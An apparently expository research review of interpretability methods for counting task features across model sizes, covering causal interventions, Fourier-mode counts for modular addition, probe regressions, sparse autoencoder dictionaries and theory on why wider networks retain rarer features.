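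This favours Huang and colleagues' result, which comes from the residual stream, but their task also has a weakness, because it has only 100 possible first tokens. In a wide network, some direction will probably put the hidden states of these tokens in the right order even before the network has computed that order. DAS could combine this direction with one that a later layer will use for the value, and the exchange would then succeed too early in the network. Training DAS on exchanges among 80 of the tokens and testing it with the other 20 as sources would expose this, because a direction that fit the first 80 only by chance would put the others in the wrong order.

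### When the map can be nonlinear

DAS can find only features that lie along straight directions. A network could also use a feature that no linear probe can read, such as the XOR of two coordinates. To include such features, a researcher could replace the rotation with any invertible map $\phi$:

$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\left(S\,\phi(h_s) + (I-S)\,\phi(h_b)\right)$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be as complex as necessary, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a finite or infinite list and that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer. It also assumes that, at each layer, every possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it, and that the network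 has enough coordinates, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.

The comparison task shows roughly how this can happen. Each token has its own hidden state, so $\phi$ can recognise the token and write its secret value into the first coordinate, even if the network doesn't represent that value anywhere. After the exchange, the inverse map can turn the value 70 into something very close to the hidden state of the token whose value is 70. The researcher has in effect replaced the whole token, so any network that solves the task will give the predicted answer.

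The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments went further. They trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate step identified the order of the names. The exchanges succeeded 100 per cent of the time on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

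Testing such a map on new data isn't always enough to catch the problem, since Sutter and colleagues measured success on held-out examples. This suggests that their maps hadn't merely memorised their examples, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

Restricting the map to rotations works better. For the largest Pythia model, rotations succeeded almost perfectly only once training was complete, and their success tracked the model's accuracy on the task. Rotations could miss features that a network uses in a nonlinear form, but this may not matter much in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. This is only moderately reassuring, because researchers have mostly searched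 with linear methods.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be, and note that research on probes never settled this question either. But Huang and colleagues exchanged only a single direction, which gives the map very little capacity to do the task itself. Running DAS on an untrained copy of their network would still be worthwhile, because earlier studies sometimes got above-chance results on random networks even without complex maps.

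### How far a successful test extends

A successful exchange supports the claim that the model tested uses the feature at that site on those inputs. Huang and colleagues tested isolated pairs of tokens, so their result doesn't show that the network would use the same order if the two words appeared in an ordinary sentence. Context can matter, since BERT's use of phrase boundaries changed when the researchers masked a single word. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, which supports a broader claim, though still about one kind of sentence.

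The site matters because a network can move a feature from one token to another. If exchanging the first token's value at layer 10 has no effect, that might only mean that the second token had already received the value at an earlier layer. A successful exchange at layer 1 doesn't rule out a second route to the answer, particularly when some of the exchanges fail.

A result for one model is also weak evidence about a smaller one. The predicted answers are based on the network comparing two values correctly, so an exchange will usually fail in a model that fails the task, whether the model lacks the order of the tokens or represents it without using it. Huang and colleagues therefore ran DAS on models that had clearly learned the task, and then used regression to measure how readable the order was in all the models. For the models that had not learned the task, they have evidence about whether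 the feature is accessible, but not about whether the network uses it.

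## Counting task features and comparing the counts

To compare models of different sizes, Huang and colleagues needed a numerical measure of whether a network contains a feature. They used a different measure for each kind of network and task, and each measure depends partly on choices unrelated to what the network learned.

### Captured signal

The simplest measure comes from small linear networks trained before the language models. Each network receives a vector of 1,024 random numbers and has to solve a mixture of regression tasks, usually 32. The answer to each task depends only on the input's components along certain fixed directions $b_1, b_2, \dots$, which are the task's features. The network compresses the input to $N$ weighted sums, where $N$ is its width, and then computes each task's answer from those sums.

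Because the compression is linear, the network keeps the part of the input that lies in an $N$-dimensional subspace and loses the rest. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto that subspace, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance that feature $j$ contributes to the answer. The task's covariance matrix is $C = \sum_j \lambda_j b_j b_j^\top$, and the captured signal is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(PC)}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lVert P b_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

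The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value $\lVert P b_j\rVert^2$ is 1 if the network keeps all of feature $j$ and 0 if it keeps none, so $s$ is the average of these values over the features, weighted by variance. In these networks $s$ also measures performance, because with the best possible output weights, the squared error on the task is $1-s$ times the error from always guessing the average.

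Even a random subspace captures some signal. If the input has $d$ dimensions, a random subspace of width $N$ contains on average a fraction $N/d$ of every direction. The corrected score is therefore

$$\tilde s = \frac{s - N/d}{1 - N/d}$$

which is 0 on average for a random subspace and 1 for a network that keeps everything the task needs.

Suppose a task has three features with variances 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and a network keeps all of the first and none of the others. Its captured signal is $1/(11/6)$, or about 0.55. At a width of 128, chance is 128/1,024 = 0.125, so the corrected score is 0.48. Chance rises to 0.5 at a width of 512, which lowers the corrected score to 0.09.

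The network that scores 0.09 contains one feature completely and misses the other two. A random subspace of width 512 would almost never do this, and would instead contain about half of each feature. The average hides this difference, which makes 0.09 easy to misread as "nearly random", so it helps to report the features separately as well. The score can also be negative. If the network of width 512 kept only the second feature, it would score −0.45, because it would have used its width for other tasks.

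Computing the captured signal requires a full list of the directions a task needs and the variance of each. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so Huang and colleagues measured the OLMo models in other ways.

### How sines and cosines add numbers

For modular addition, they counted Fourier modes. In the earlier example, the two tokens have values 70 and 45, and the right answer is 15. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 3.6 degrees, so 70 is at 252 degrees and 45 is at 162 degrees. The angles add up to 414 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54 degrees, the angle of 15.

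The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, but it can combine them with two identities from school trigonometry. With $w = 2\pi k/100$ for frequency $k$,

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 70 and 45, the first gives $(-0.309)(-0.951) - (-0.951)(0.309) = 0.588$, the cosine of 54 degrees. The second gives 0.809, the sine of 54 degrees.

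The network then has to choose among the 100 possible answers. It can score each candidate $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

This is a weighted sum of two numbers it already has, with weights that depend only on $c$. The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores slightly less. For example, 14 and 16 both score 0.998.

Adding a second frequency widens the gap between 15 and 16. At frequency 7, each unit is a turn of 25.2 degrees, so 16 scores only 0.905. The highest-scoring wrong answer is now 58, because 43 steps of 25.2 degrees come to almost exactly three full turns. But 58 scores very low at frequency 1. When the network adds the two scores, 15 gets 2, 16 gets 1.90 and 58 gets 0.09.

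Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in its output scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses Fourier features in a two-layer network without attention, so the method isn't unique to transformers.

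### Counting the modes

At each level of the network, Huang and colleagues average the hidden states of all pairs with the same answer. This gives 100 average vectors, one for each answer from 0 to 99. If the averages cover all 10,000 pairs, every token appears exactly once in each position for any given answer. Anything that depends on only one of the two tokens then contributes equally to all 100 averages, so the differences between them must come from the combination of the two tokens.

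The next step is to divide the variance of these averages among the frequencies. Let $V_j$ be the list of 100 values that coordinate $j$ takes, after subtracting their mean. Let $\phi_k^{\cos}$ and $\phi_k^{\sin}$ be the cosine and sine of frequency $k$ at the values 0 to 99, scaled to length 1. The share of frequency $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_j \left(\langle \phi_k^{\cos}, V_j\rangle^2 + \langle \phi_k^{\sin}, V_j\rangle^2\right)}{\sum_j \lVert V_j\rVert^2}$$

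The shares add up to 1. For a modulus $P$, an even spread would give each frequency a share of $2/(P-1)$, and a frequency counts as a mode if its share is more than twice that. For $P = 100$, the even share is about 0.020 and the threshold about 0.040. Frequency 50 has an even share half as large, because its sine is zero at every whole number, so its share must be more than four times its even share to count as a mode. The total count is the sum of the modes at all levels, from level 0 to the last layer.

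A level can have at most 24 modes, because 25 shares above 4/99 would add up to more than 1. The 16-layer models have 17 levels and therefore at most 408 modes, while the 8-layer 4M model has nine levels and at most 216. If level 0 is the token vector before the first layer, as is usual, it can't yet contain the sum, so the maximums drop to 384 and 192.

Some simple cases show how the count behaves if the same pattern occurs at every level:

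| Spread of variance | Modes per level | Total, 16 layers | Total, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one frequency | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Evenly over 5 | 5 | 85 | 45 |
| Evenly over 24 | 24 | 408 | 216 |
| Evenly over 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes a network that solves the task the way Nanda and colleagues' network did. The count is 85 in a deep model and 45 in a shallow one, although both use the same frequencies. Counting each frequency once, or dividing by the number of levels, would remove this difference.

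The drop from 24 to 0 is an artificial case, but real networks could come close to it. For example, the last layer might represent each of the 100 answers along its own perpendicular direction, all equally strongly. That would be a good way to output the answer, but it would spread the variance evenly, so the level would contribute no modes.

A network with more modes does not necessarily have a better solution either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks trained with different learning rules on addition modulo 31. Both solve the task and rely on a small set of frequencies, but one spreads its dependence over more of them and could easily rank higher in a count of modes.

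*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) even treats a fall in the number of strong frequencies as a sign of progress. It studies networks during grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. As networks learn addition, a few frequencies come to dominate. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' count, which would rise from around zero to a handful over the same period. An increase from zero to five probably means the network has learned the method, but it is much less clear what an increase from five to 20 would mean.

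The threshold also doesn't account for how much the shares vary by chance. If the 100 averages differed at random along a single direction, about 6.7 frequencies per level would pass, or about 113 over 17 levels. With ten equally strong directions, the expected total would fall to about 4. Hidden states often vary mostly along a few directions, so the number of false modes could differ a lot between models. Recounting after randomly reassigning the values 0 to 99 to the averages would measure the number of false modes in each model.

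Huang and colleagues chose a threshold of twice the even share because raising it to three times made no significant difference to how the count related to grokking. This supports their result but not the absolute counts, since the higher threshold allows at most 16 modes per level.

The count also depends on how the researcher orders the values. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found strong components at every frequency, which suggested that networks multiply by a messier method than they use to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes these components to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the sixth power, which is 1. When the numbers are arranged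 by exponent, the network's representation has only a few strong frequencies. In the ordinary order, a count of modes could have come out near zero even though the network was using sines and cosines.

### A regression on fifty components

For the comparison task, the measure is how well the regression on the top 50 principal components predicts each token's value. Fifty components equal 78 per cent of the smallest model's width and 1.2 per cent of the largest model's.

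The importance of that difference depends on which hidden states the components come from, which Huang and colleagues do not specify. If they come from the 100 task tokens, the regression uses about half of the 99 possible directions in every model except the smallest. If they come from ordinary text, the direction that represents the order could easily fall outside the top 50 components in a wide network. That would make wide networks look worse than they are, so it can't explain an advantage for larger models.

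A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues do not report a score on held-out tokens. If they scored the regression on the tokens used for fitting, the chance level is the 50/99, or about 0.5, that a random order gets. Statisticians correct for this with the adjusted $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = \frac{R^2 - 50/99}{1 - 50/99}$$

This has the same form as the corrected captured signal, with 50/99 in place of $N/d$. It turns an $R^2$ of 0.8 into 0.60 and an $R^2$ of 0.5 into roughly zero.

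The chance level is the same at every width in the study, so chance alone would not produce a rising curve. But a model that scores 0.5 has learned nothing about the order, and a reader who took zero as the baseline would think it had learned half. Scores on held-out tokens would show how much of the order a model had learned, and they would take almost no extra work to compute.

Both language-model measures also favour one solution, because the features come from models that had clearly learned the task. A small model that used a different method could get a low score even if its method worked well. Test accuracy is a useful check, because a model with high accuracy and a low feature score probably has another solution. If both are low, the model may still have part of a solution, such as the right order for some of the tokens or separate facts about particular pairs.

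### Counting features nobody chose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids having to choose the features in advance. It is a small network trained to reproduce hidden states by way of a much longer vector that is mostly zeros. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, describe the standard form:

$$z = \phi(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The hidden state $h$ has $d$ coordinates and $z$ has $F$, with $F$ much larger than $d$. The function $\phi$ sets most coordinates of $z$ to zero, for example by keeping only the $K$ largest. Training makes the copy $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers call each coordinate of $z$ a latent and the whole set a dictionary. Each latent has its own direction in the hidden state, given by a column of $W_d$, and is a candidate feature.

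There are usually too many latents for people to inspect, so a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of trade tariffs". To test the explanation, the model then uses it to predict where the latent is active in other passages. Researchers can count the latents that are active often enough, or those whose explanations predict activity accurately enough.

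Garg and colleagues point out that SAEs assume that networks store features as directions and that a linear readout can recover them. Like linear probes, SAEs can therefore miss features that a narrow network stores in superposition.

The count can never exceed $F$, which the researcher chooses. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ten language models using 16,384 latents for each, with 20 active at a time. It measures how long features stay active rather than how many there are, which makes sense because every model has the same maximum count. A dictionary of that size would be 256 times as wide as Huang and colleagues' smallest model but only 4 times as wide as their largest. If the dictionary instead always has 64 times as many latents as the hidden state has coordinates, the maximum count rises from 4,096 in their smallest model to 262,144 in their largest, regardless of what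 the models have learned.

Even with one model, the count depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Their own kind, which picks the layer that matters most for the model's prediction at each token, found more usable features than SAEs trained on a single layer.

### One feature or several

Larger dictionaries also tend to divide the same information more finely. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small SAE with five latents, for circle, square, red, blue and green. Describing a red circle takes two of them. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the six combinations, such as "red circle", so that only one has to be active. The count then rises from five to six. With ten shapes and ten colours, it would rise from 20 to 100 without the network representing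 any more information.

Curved features have no natural number of latents. If a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, that circle could count as 4, 10 or 100 features. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to describe every point exactly, one for each end of the two axes. If only one can be active, ten latents can each cover an arc of 36 degrees with a squared error of at most about 10 per cent, and a hundred latents reduce that maximum to 0.1 per cent.

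The latents an SAE finds depend partly on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B that differed only in random seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were the same across seeds. At that overlap, two SAEs have about 223,000 different latents between them, and a third would probably add more. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the hidden state, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

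SAEs also find explainable latents in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases, explanations of the latents worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. They worked clearly worse for the smallest random copies, but the gap narrowed in the larger models. Explanation scores rose with model size for both trained and random networks, so a researcher who looked only at the trained ones could easily mistake the rise for a benefit of learning.

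Heap and colleagues suspect that the scores rise because the larger models had larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific and so easier to explain. The latents of random networks were also simpler. Most responded to only one or a few tokens, and they did not become more general in later layers, as they did in trained networks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs from a trained and a randomised Pythia model and found a little similarity between them, which is consistent with these results. A random network still turns each word into a distinct vector, so an SAE can find a "feature" for the word.

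### When a dictionary is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about counting. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that, under certain conditions, a set of hidden states has only one efficient dictionary. If those conditions held for a language model, there would be a single right answer to how many features it has.

The theorem assumes a dictionary of $M$ features that describes every hidden state exactly, with at most $K$ features active for any input. The feature directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels out. The inputs must also be varied enough that every set of $K$ features occurs together, in proportions that no finite number of fixed mixtures could reproduce. Any other exact dictionary that satisfies the same requirement on directions then has at least $K$ active features. If it has fewer than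 $M$ features in total, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

Coloured shapes can split because they fail the second condition. In the example, red and blue never occur together, and all red circles are equally red and equally circular, so a single latent for "red circle" loses no information. If redness and roundness varied independently, one latent could not describe both, and the larger dictionary would need a latent for each.

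A real SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and it copies the hidden states only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE still recovers the most common features, provided it has the right number of active latents. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, with the features ranked from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

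$$p_i \ge C_0 \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C_0$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or on the total number of features. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed in this way grows only as the square root of $m$. In simulations, SAEs did much better than the guarantee.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions found by SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE up to 131,072. They also found that splitting can reverse. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly everything that began with the letter *a*, including 96 per cent of the examples beginning with *ab*. With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent responded to only 24 per cent of the *ab* examples, because separate latents responded to combinations such as *ab* and *ap*. With 131,072 latents, the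 general feature returned and responded to 95 per cent of the *ab* examples. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents seems to have caused much of the splitting.

This is good evidence that common features are fairly stable, at least in embedding models. Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream, where Huang and colleagues looked for features. Peng and colleagues also argue that curved features fit the theory, since small groups of latents recovered the arrangement of dates and of colours. If so, the circle's latents would form a recognisable group, but the number of latents in it could still depend on the SAE.

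The theory doesn't make SAE counts a good way to compare models, though. Nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a language model, and the count grows with the size of the dictionary until the dictionary is large enough. SAEs also recover rare features last, and those are the features that larger models supposedly gain. When Huang and colleagues compared model sizes on the comparison task, the task appeared about ten times in each batch of 4.2 million tokens. If an SAE were trained on 100 million tokens of the same data, the amount that Heap and colleagues used, its training data would contain only about 240 examples of the task. The SAE could easily fail to recover the order of the tokens, even in a model that answers every pair correctly.

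### Making the numbers comparable

Comparing two sizes is easiest when the models differ only in width, as Huang and colleagues' four largest models do. Including the 8-layer model requires a measure that doesn't grow with depth, such as the number of distinct frequencies. Researchers should use the same threshold for counting a mode and the same number of principal components for every model, and the result is more convincing if it holds for several values of each. For SAEs, they would also need to report the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the SAE's training data, and repeat the count on a random-weight copy of each model.

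Training is harder to equalise. The runs on the comparison task used up to 210 billion tokens, which is about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 45 for the largest. Training computation is usually estimated as proportional to parameters times tokens, so the largest model also used about 676 times as much computation as the smallest. Matching the computation would mean giving the models very different amounts of data, including different numbers of task examples. Either choice affects the comparison, so researchers have to specify whether they matched data or computation.

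The checkpoint, the point in training at which researchers save and test the model, can matter just as much. If a larger model has more task features halfway through training, the smaller one may simply be learning them more slowly. Huang and colleagues measured the features at a series of checkpoints, which helps to distinguish slower learning from a lasting difference. A gap is much better evidence of a lasting difference if the smaller model's score has stopped rising.

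Probes on different models need the same number of labelled examples, because a wider network can give the probe more weights to fit. In the comparison task, the number of tokens limits the labelled examples to 100 separate values, however many pairs the researcher runs through the network. A natural task has no such limit, so the researcher has to choose a number and, ideally, repeat the comparison with more and fewer labels.

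## Why wider networks can keep more task features

Huang and colleagues base their explanation on the small linear networks in which they measured captured signal. These networks are simple enough that a short proof gives the best set of features for each width, and a little more work shows why a narrow network can't keep a rare feature.

### One layer shared by many tasks

The model has a teacher, which is a fixed formula that produces the right answers, and a student, which is the network that has to learn them. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples. Its features $b_{k,1}, b_{k,2}, \dots$ have strengths $\lambda_{k,1}, \lambda_{k,2}, \dots$, the variances they contribute to the answer. For an input $x$, the teacher's answer is a list of numbers, one for each feature:

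$$y_{k,j} = \sqrt{\lambda_{k,j}}\; b_{k,j}^\top x$$

All the features are perpendicular to each other, including those of different tasks, so learning one task doesn't help with another.

The student compresses the input to $h = U^\top x$, which has $N$ coordinates, and then applies a set of output weights $D_k$ that belongs to the task. Each example comes with the number of its task, so the student always uses the right output weights. The tasks compete only for room in the shared layer $U$. Training minimises

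$$L = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathbb E\,\lVert y_k - D_k U^\top x\rVert^2$$

### Which features the best layer keeps

Let $c_{k,j}$ be the fraction of feature $b_{k,j}$ that the layer keeps. With the best output weights, the total error is

$$L = \sum_{k,j} \pi_k\lambda_{k,j}\,(1 - c_{k,j})$$

Each fraction $c_{k,j}$ is at most 1, and because the layer has $N$ dimensions and the features are perpendicular, the fractions add up to at most $N$. Shifting any amount from a feature with a larger product $\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$ to one with a smaller product raises the error, so the error is lowest when the layer fully keeps the $N$ features with the largest products and drops the rest. Huang and colleagues call this product of task frequency and feature strength the feature's utility.

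For example, suppose three tasks have frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each has three features with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The nine utilities, with their ranks, are:

| Task frequency | Strength 1 | Strength 1/4 | Strength 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 (1st) | 0.175 (3rd) | 0.078 (5th) |
| 0.2 | 0.200 (2nd) | 0.050 (6th) | 0.022 (8th) |
| 0.1 | 0.100 (4th) | 0.025 (7th) | 0.011 (9th) |

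At width 3, the best layer keeps two features of the most common task, one feature of the next most common and none of the rarest. At width 4, the best layer also keeps the first feature of the rarest task, whose captured signal rises from 0 to 0.73.

A network of width 3 has enough room to keep all three of the rarest task's features and solve that task perfectly, but its total error would then be more than four times as high. The network leaves the rare task out because of the mixture of training data.

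This model assumes that the total number of features equals the network's width, at least until the features run out. The result is about which features a network keeps, so citing it as evidence that wider networks contain more features overall would be circular.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models learn more complex tasks, meaning tasks whose feature strengths fall off slowly. The ordering result implies that a complex task can take up more of a layer's width than an equally common simple task and still be further from being solved. Suppose each task has 32 features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on for the simple task and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for the complex one. The best layer keeps the first three features of the complex task before the second feature of the simple one. At that point it has 45 per cent of the complex task's variance and 62 per cent of the simple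 task's.

The proof describes the best possible layer, but training might not find it. Huang and colleagues checked this by training students of many widths on 32 tasks, and the error on each task closely followed the prediction. In a simplified version, every task had a single feature of the same strength, so a network of width $N$ should learn exactly the $N$ most common tasks. They trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64, and each task was first learned at the predicted width, to within the gaps between the widths tested. Even after a million steps, ten times the usual length, the error on tasks that didn't fit was still about the same as from guessing the average.

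### How a narrow network overwrites a rare feature

In each training step, task $k$ changes the layer in proportion to $(I-P)C_kU$, where $P$ projects onto the space the layer represents and $C_k$ is the task's covariance matrix. Because $I-P$ removes the part of $C_kU$ that lies in this space, a task can change the layer only through what the layer does not yet represent.

Let $M_F = \sum_{k\in F}\pi_k C_k$ combine the common tasks $F$, and let $\delta_F = \mathrm{Tr}((I-P)M_F)$ be the part of their variance that remains unexplained. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient $G_F$ from the common tasks satisfies

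$$\lVert G_F\rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the largest utility among the common features. The proof splits the gradient into two factors, one no larger than $\sqrt{\delta_F}$ and the other no larger than $\sqrt{\mu_1}$.

In the example, the tasks with frequencies 0.7 and 0.2 count as common. A layer of width 3 that keeps the three best features of these tasks leaves 0.15 unexplained, so the bound is 0.65. At width 5 the bound falls to 0.25, and at width 6 it is zero because the layer has every common feature.

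But this is only an upper limit. If the layer of width 3 contains exactly the three best common features, the gradient from the common tasks is zero, even though 0.15 remains unexplained. The result depends on what happens after a rare example disturbs the layer.

Suppose an update tilts the weakest common feature in the layer, with utility $\mu_N$, by an angle $\theta$ towards a rare feature with utility $\pi_r\lambda_r$. The total error changes by

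$$(\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$$

If the common feature has the higher utility, the tilt raises the error and later updates reverse it. If the rare feature has the higher utility, the tilt lowers the error and continues. The critical width for a rare feature is the smallest $N$ at which the utility of the weakest common feature, $\mu_N$, is no larger than the rare feature's utility, $\pi_r\lambda_r$. The first feature of the rarest task has utility 0.1 and a critical width of 4. At width 3 it would have to displace a common feature with utility 0.175, but at width 4 it displaces one with utility 0.078, so the common tasks still lose something when the network learns the rare one.

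Huang and colleagues work out the speed of the reversal for a layer with a single neuron. The neuron points along a common task's feature, except for a small angle $\theta_0$ towards a rare task's feature, left over from a rare example. Each step on the common task, with learning rate $\eta$, multiplies the angle by about $1-2\eta$. After $G$ such steps it is

$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

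With a learning rate of 0.001, 88 per cent of the angle is left after 64 steps and 8 per cent after 1,280. After the longer gap, learning from the next rare example starts almost from the beginning. With two neurons, each settles on a different task and the loop ends.

### Rare examples in bursts

The single neuron would settle on the common task however the rare examples were spaced. To find out whether spacing matters in larger networks, Huang and colleagues withheld examples of the rarest task for $G$ steps, then put all the withheld examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. At a frequency of 0.0006 and 512 examples per batch, that batch contains about 20 rare examples when $G = 64$ and about 393 when $G = 1{,}280$.

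In narrow networks, the captured signal for the rare task rose with each burst and fell back to nearly zero before the next one. Wide networks kept much of each gain, so the signal grew from burst to burst. Longer gaps between bursts lowered the signal at the end of training at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks. The signal for the common tasks hardly changed.

Some of the difference between widths can arise without forgetting between bursts. If task frequencies fall as $1/k^2$ and feature strengths as $1/j^2$, the rarest of 32 tasks has a frequency of 0.0006, and 113 features of other tasks have higher utility than its first feature. Networks of width 32 or 96, two of the sizes in the simulation, should therefore lack that feature even if the task's examples arrive evenly. Runs in which the tasks also differed in complexity give better evidence of forgetting. A network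 of medium width learned the lowest-utility task only when the gaps between bursts were short, and these runs differed only in spacing.

The optimiser could also explain part of the effect. Huang and colleagues capped the size of each gradient and used AdamW, a method that rescales gradients, so a batch with 20 times as many rare examples probably didn't move the weights 20 times as far. That would make bursts less effective at any width, so it doesn't obviously explain why the effect was stronger in narrow networks.

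### Skills that a network has or lacks

A related account, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), treats knowledge as a list of separate skills. It assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, learns the most used skills first, and uses the same number of parameters, $C$, for each one. A network with $N$ parameters then has about $N/C$ skills. If the $k$-th most used skill is useful with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the avoidable error after learning $n$ skills is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The average error therefore falls smoothly as networks grow, although each skill is learned in one jump.

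One test of the idea used 500 puzzles. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Larger networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller version with five puzzles and found that a two-layer network needs about four hidden units for each puzzle. If so, the number of skills counted in such a network should rise by one for about every four hidden units added.

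The order is much the same as in Huang and colleagues' proof, with whole skills in place of features, but the dynamics differ. In Nam and colleagues' model, learning one skill has no effect on any other, so they can solve it exactly, and common skills never overwrite rare ones. Their real networks were less orderly than the model, and narrow ones sometimes learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

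It is less clear that language skills are separate. Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes instead of one, which suggests that most tokens depend on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which revises the theory, reports that the original version predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with training.

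### Features that share dimensions

Every feature in Huang and colleagues' linear networks is active in every input, which rules out superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, as the ordering result predicts. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The network could keep more features than it had dimensions because its last step, unlike any in the linear students, was nonlinear and filtered out some of the interference.

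When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, whether the feature count equals the width depends on the counting method. Four features in two dimensions can be counted as four, or each can be counted as half a dimension, for a total of two. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) used the second method on 3,200 toy networks and found that the fractions added up to approximately the width, even when there were more features than dimensions.

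In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, networks kept only the most frequent features, and the error came from the features they dropped. With a lot of superposition, they represented every feature, and the error came from overlaps between features. The squares of these overlaps shrink in proportion to one over the width. The number of strongly represented features was about half the square of the width, so doubling the width would quadruple it. The remaining features were also represented but overlapped more.

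If language models work like this, the scores of linear probes could rise with width only because interference falls.

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models. The squared overlaps between the vectors for output tokens fell roughly as one over the width. The part of the error that depends on model size did too, with a fitted exponent of 0.91. The overlaps are weak evidence by themselves, since random vectors have the same average squared overlap. The analysis also treats tokens as the features and leaves out what happens inside the layers, so it provides little evidence about quantities the model computes, such as the order of two numbers.

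### Lucky neurons and faster learning

Width might also help a network find a feature in the first place. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied a single task, deciding whether the number of 1s among a few relevant inputs is odd or even. Each neuron starts with random weights, and the few whose weights happen to fall on the relevant inputs can learn from less data. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

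Suppose that only two of 100 inputs matter and each neuron starts connected to ten inputs chosen at random. A neuron has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being connected to both. The chance that at least one neuron is connected to both is 44 per cent at width 64, 83 per cent at width 192 and over 99.9 per cent at width 1,024.

In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. The networks were trained on only one task, so competition between tasks can't explain the result. On this account, the number of features counted in narrow networks should vary a lot between random starts, and more data or more training can make up for a lack of width.

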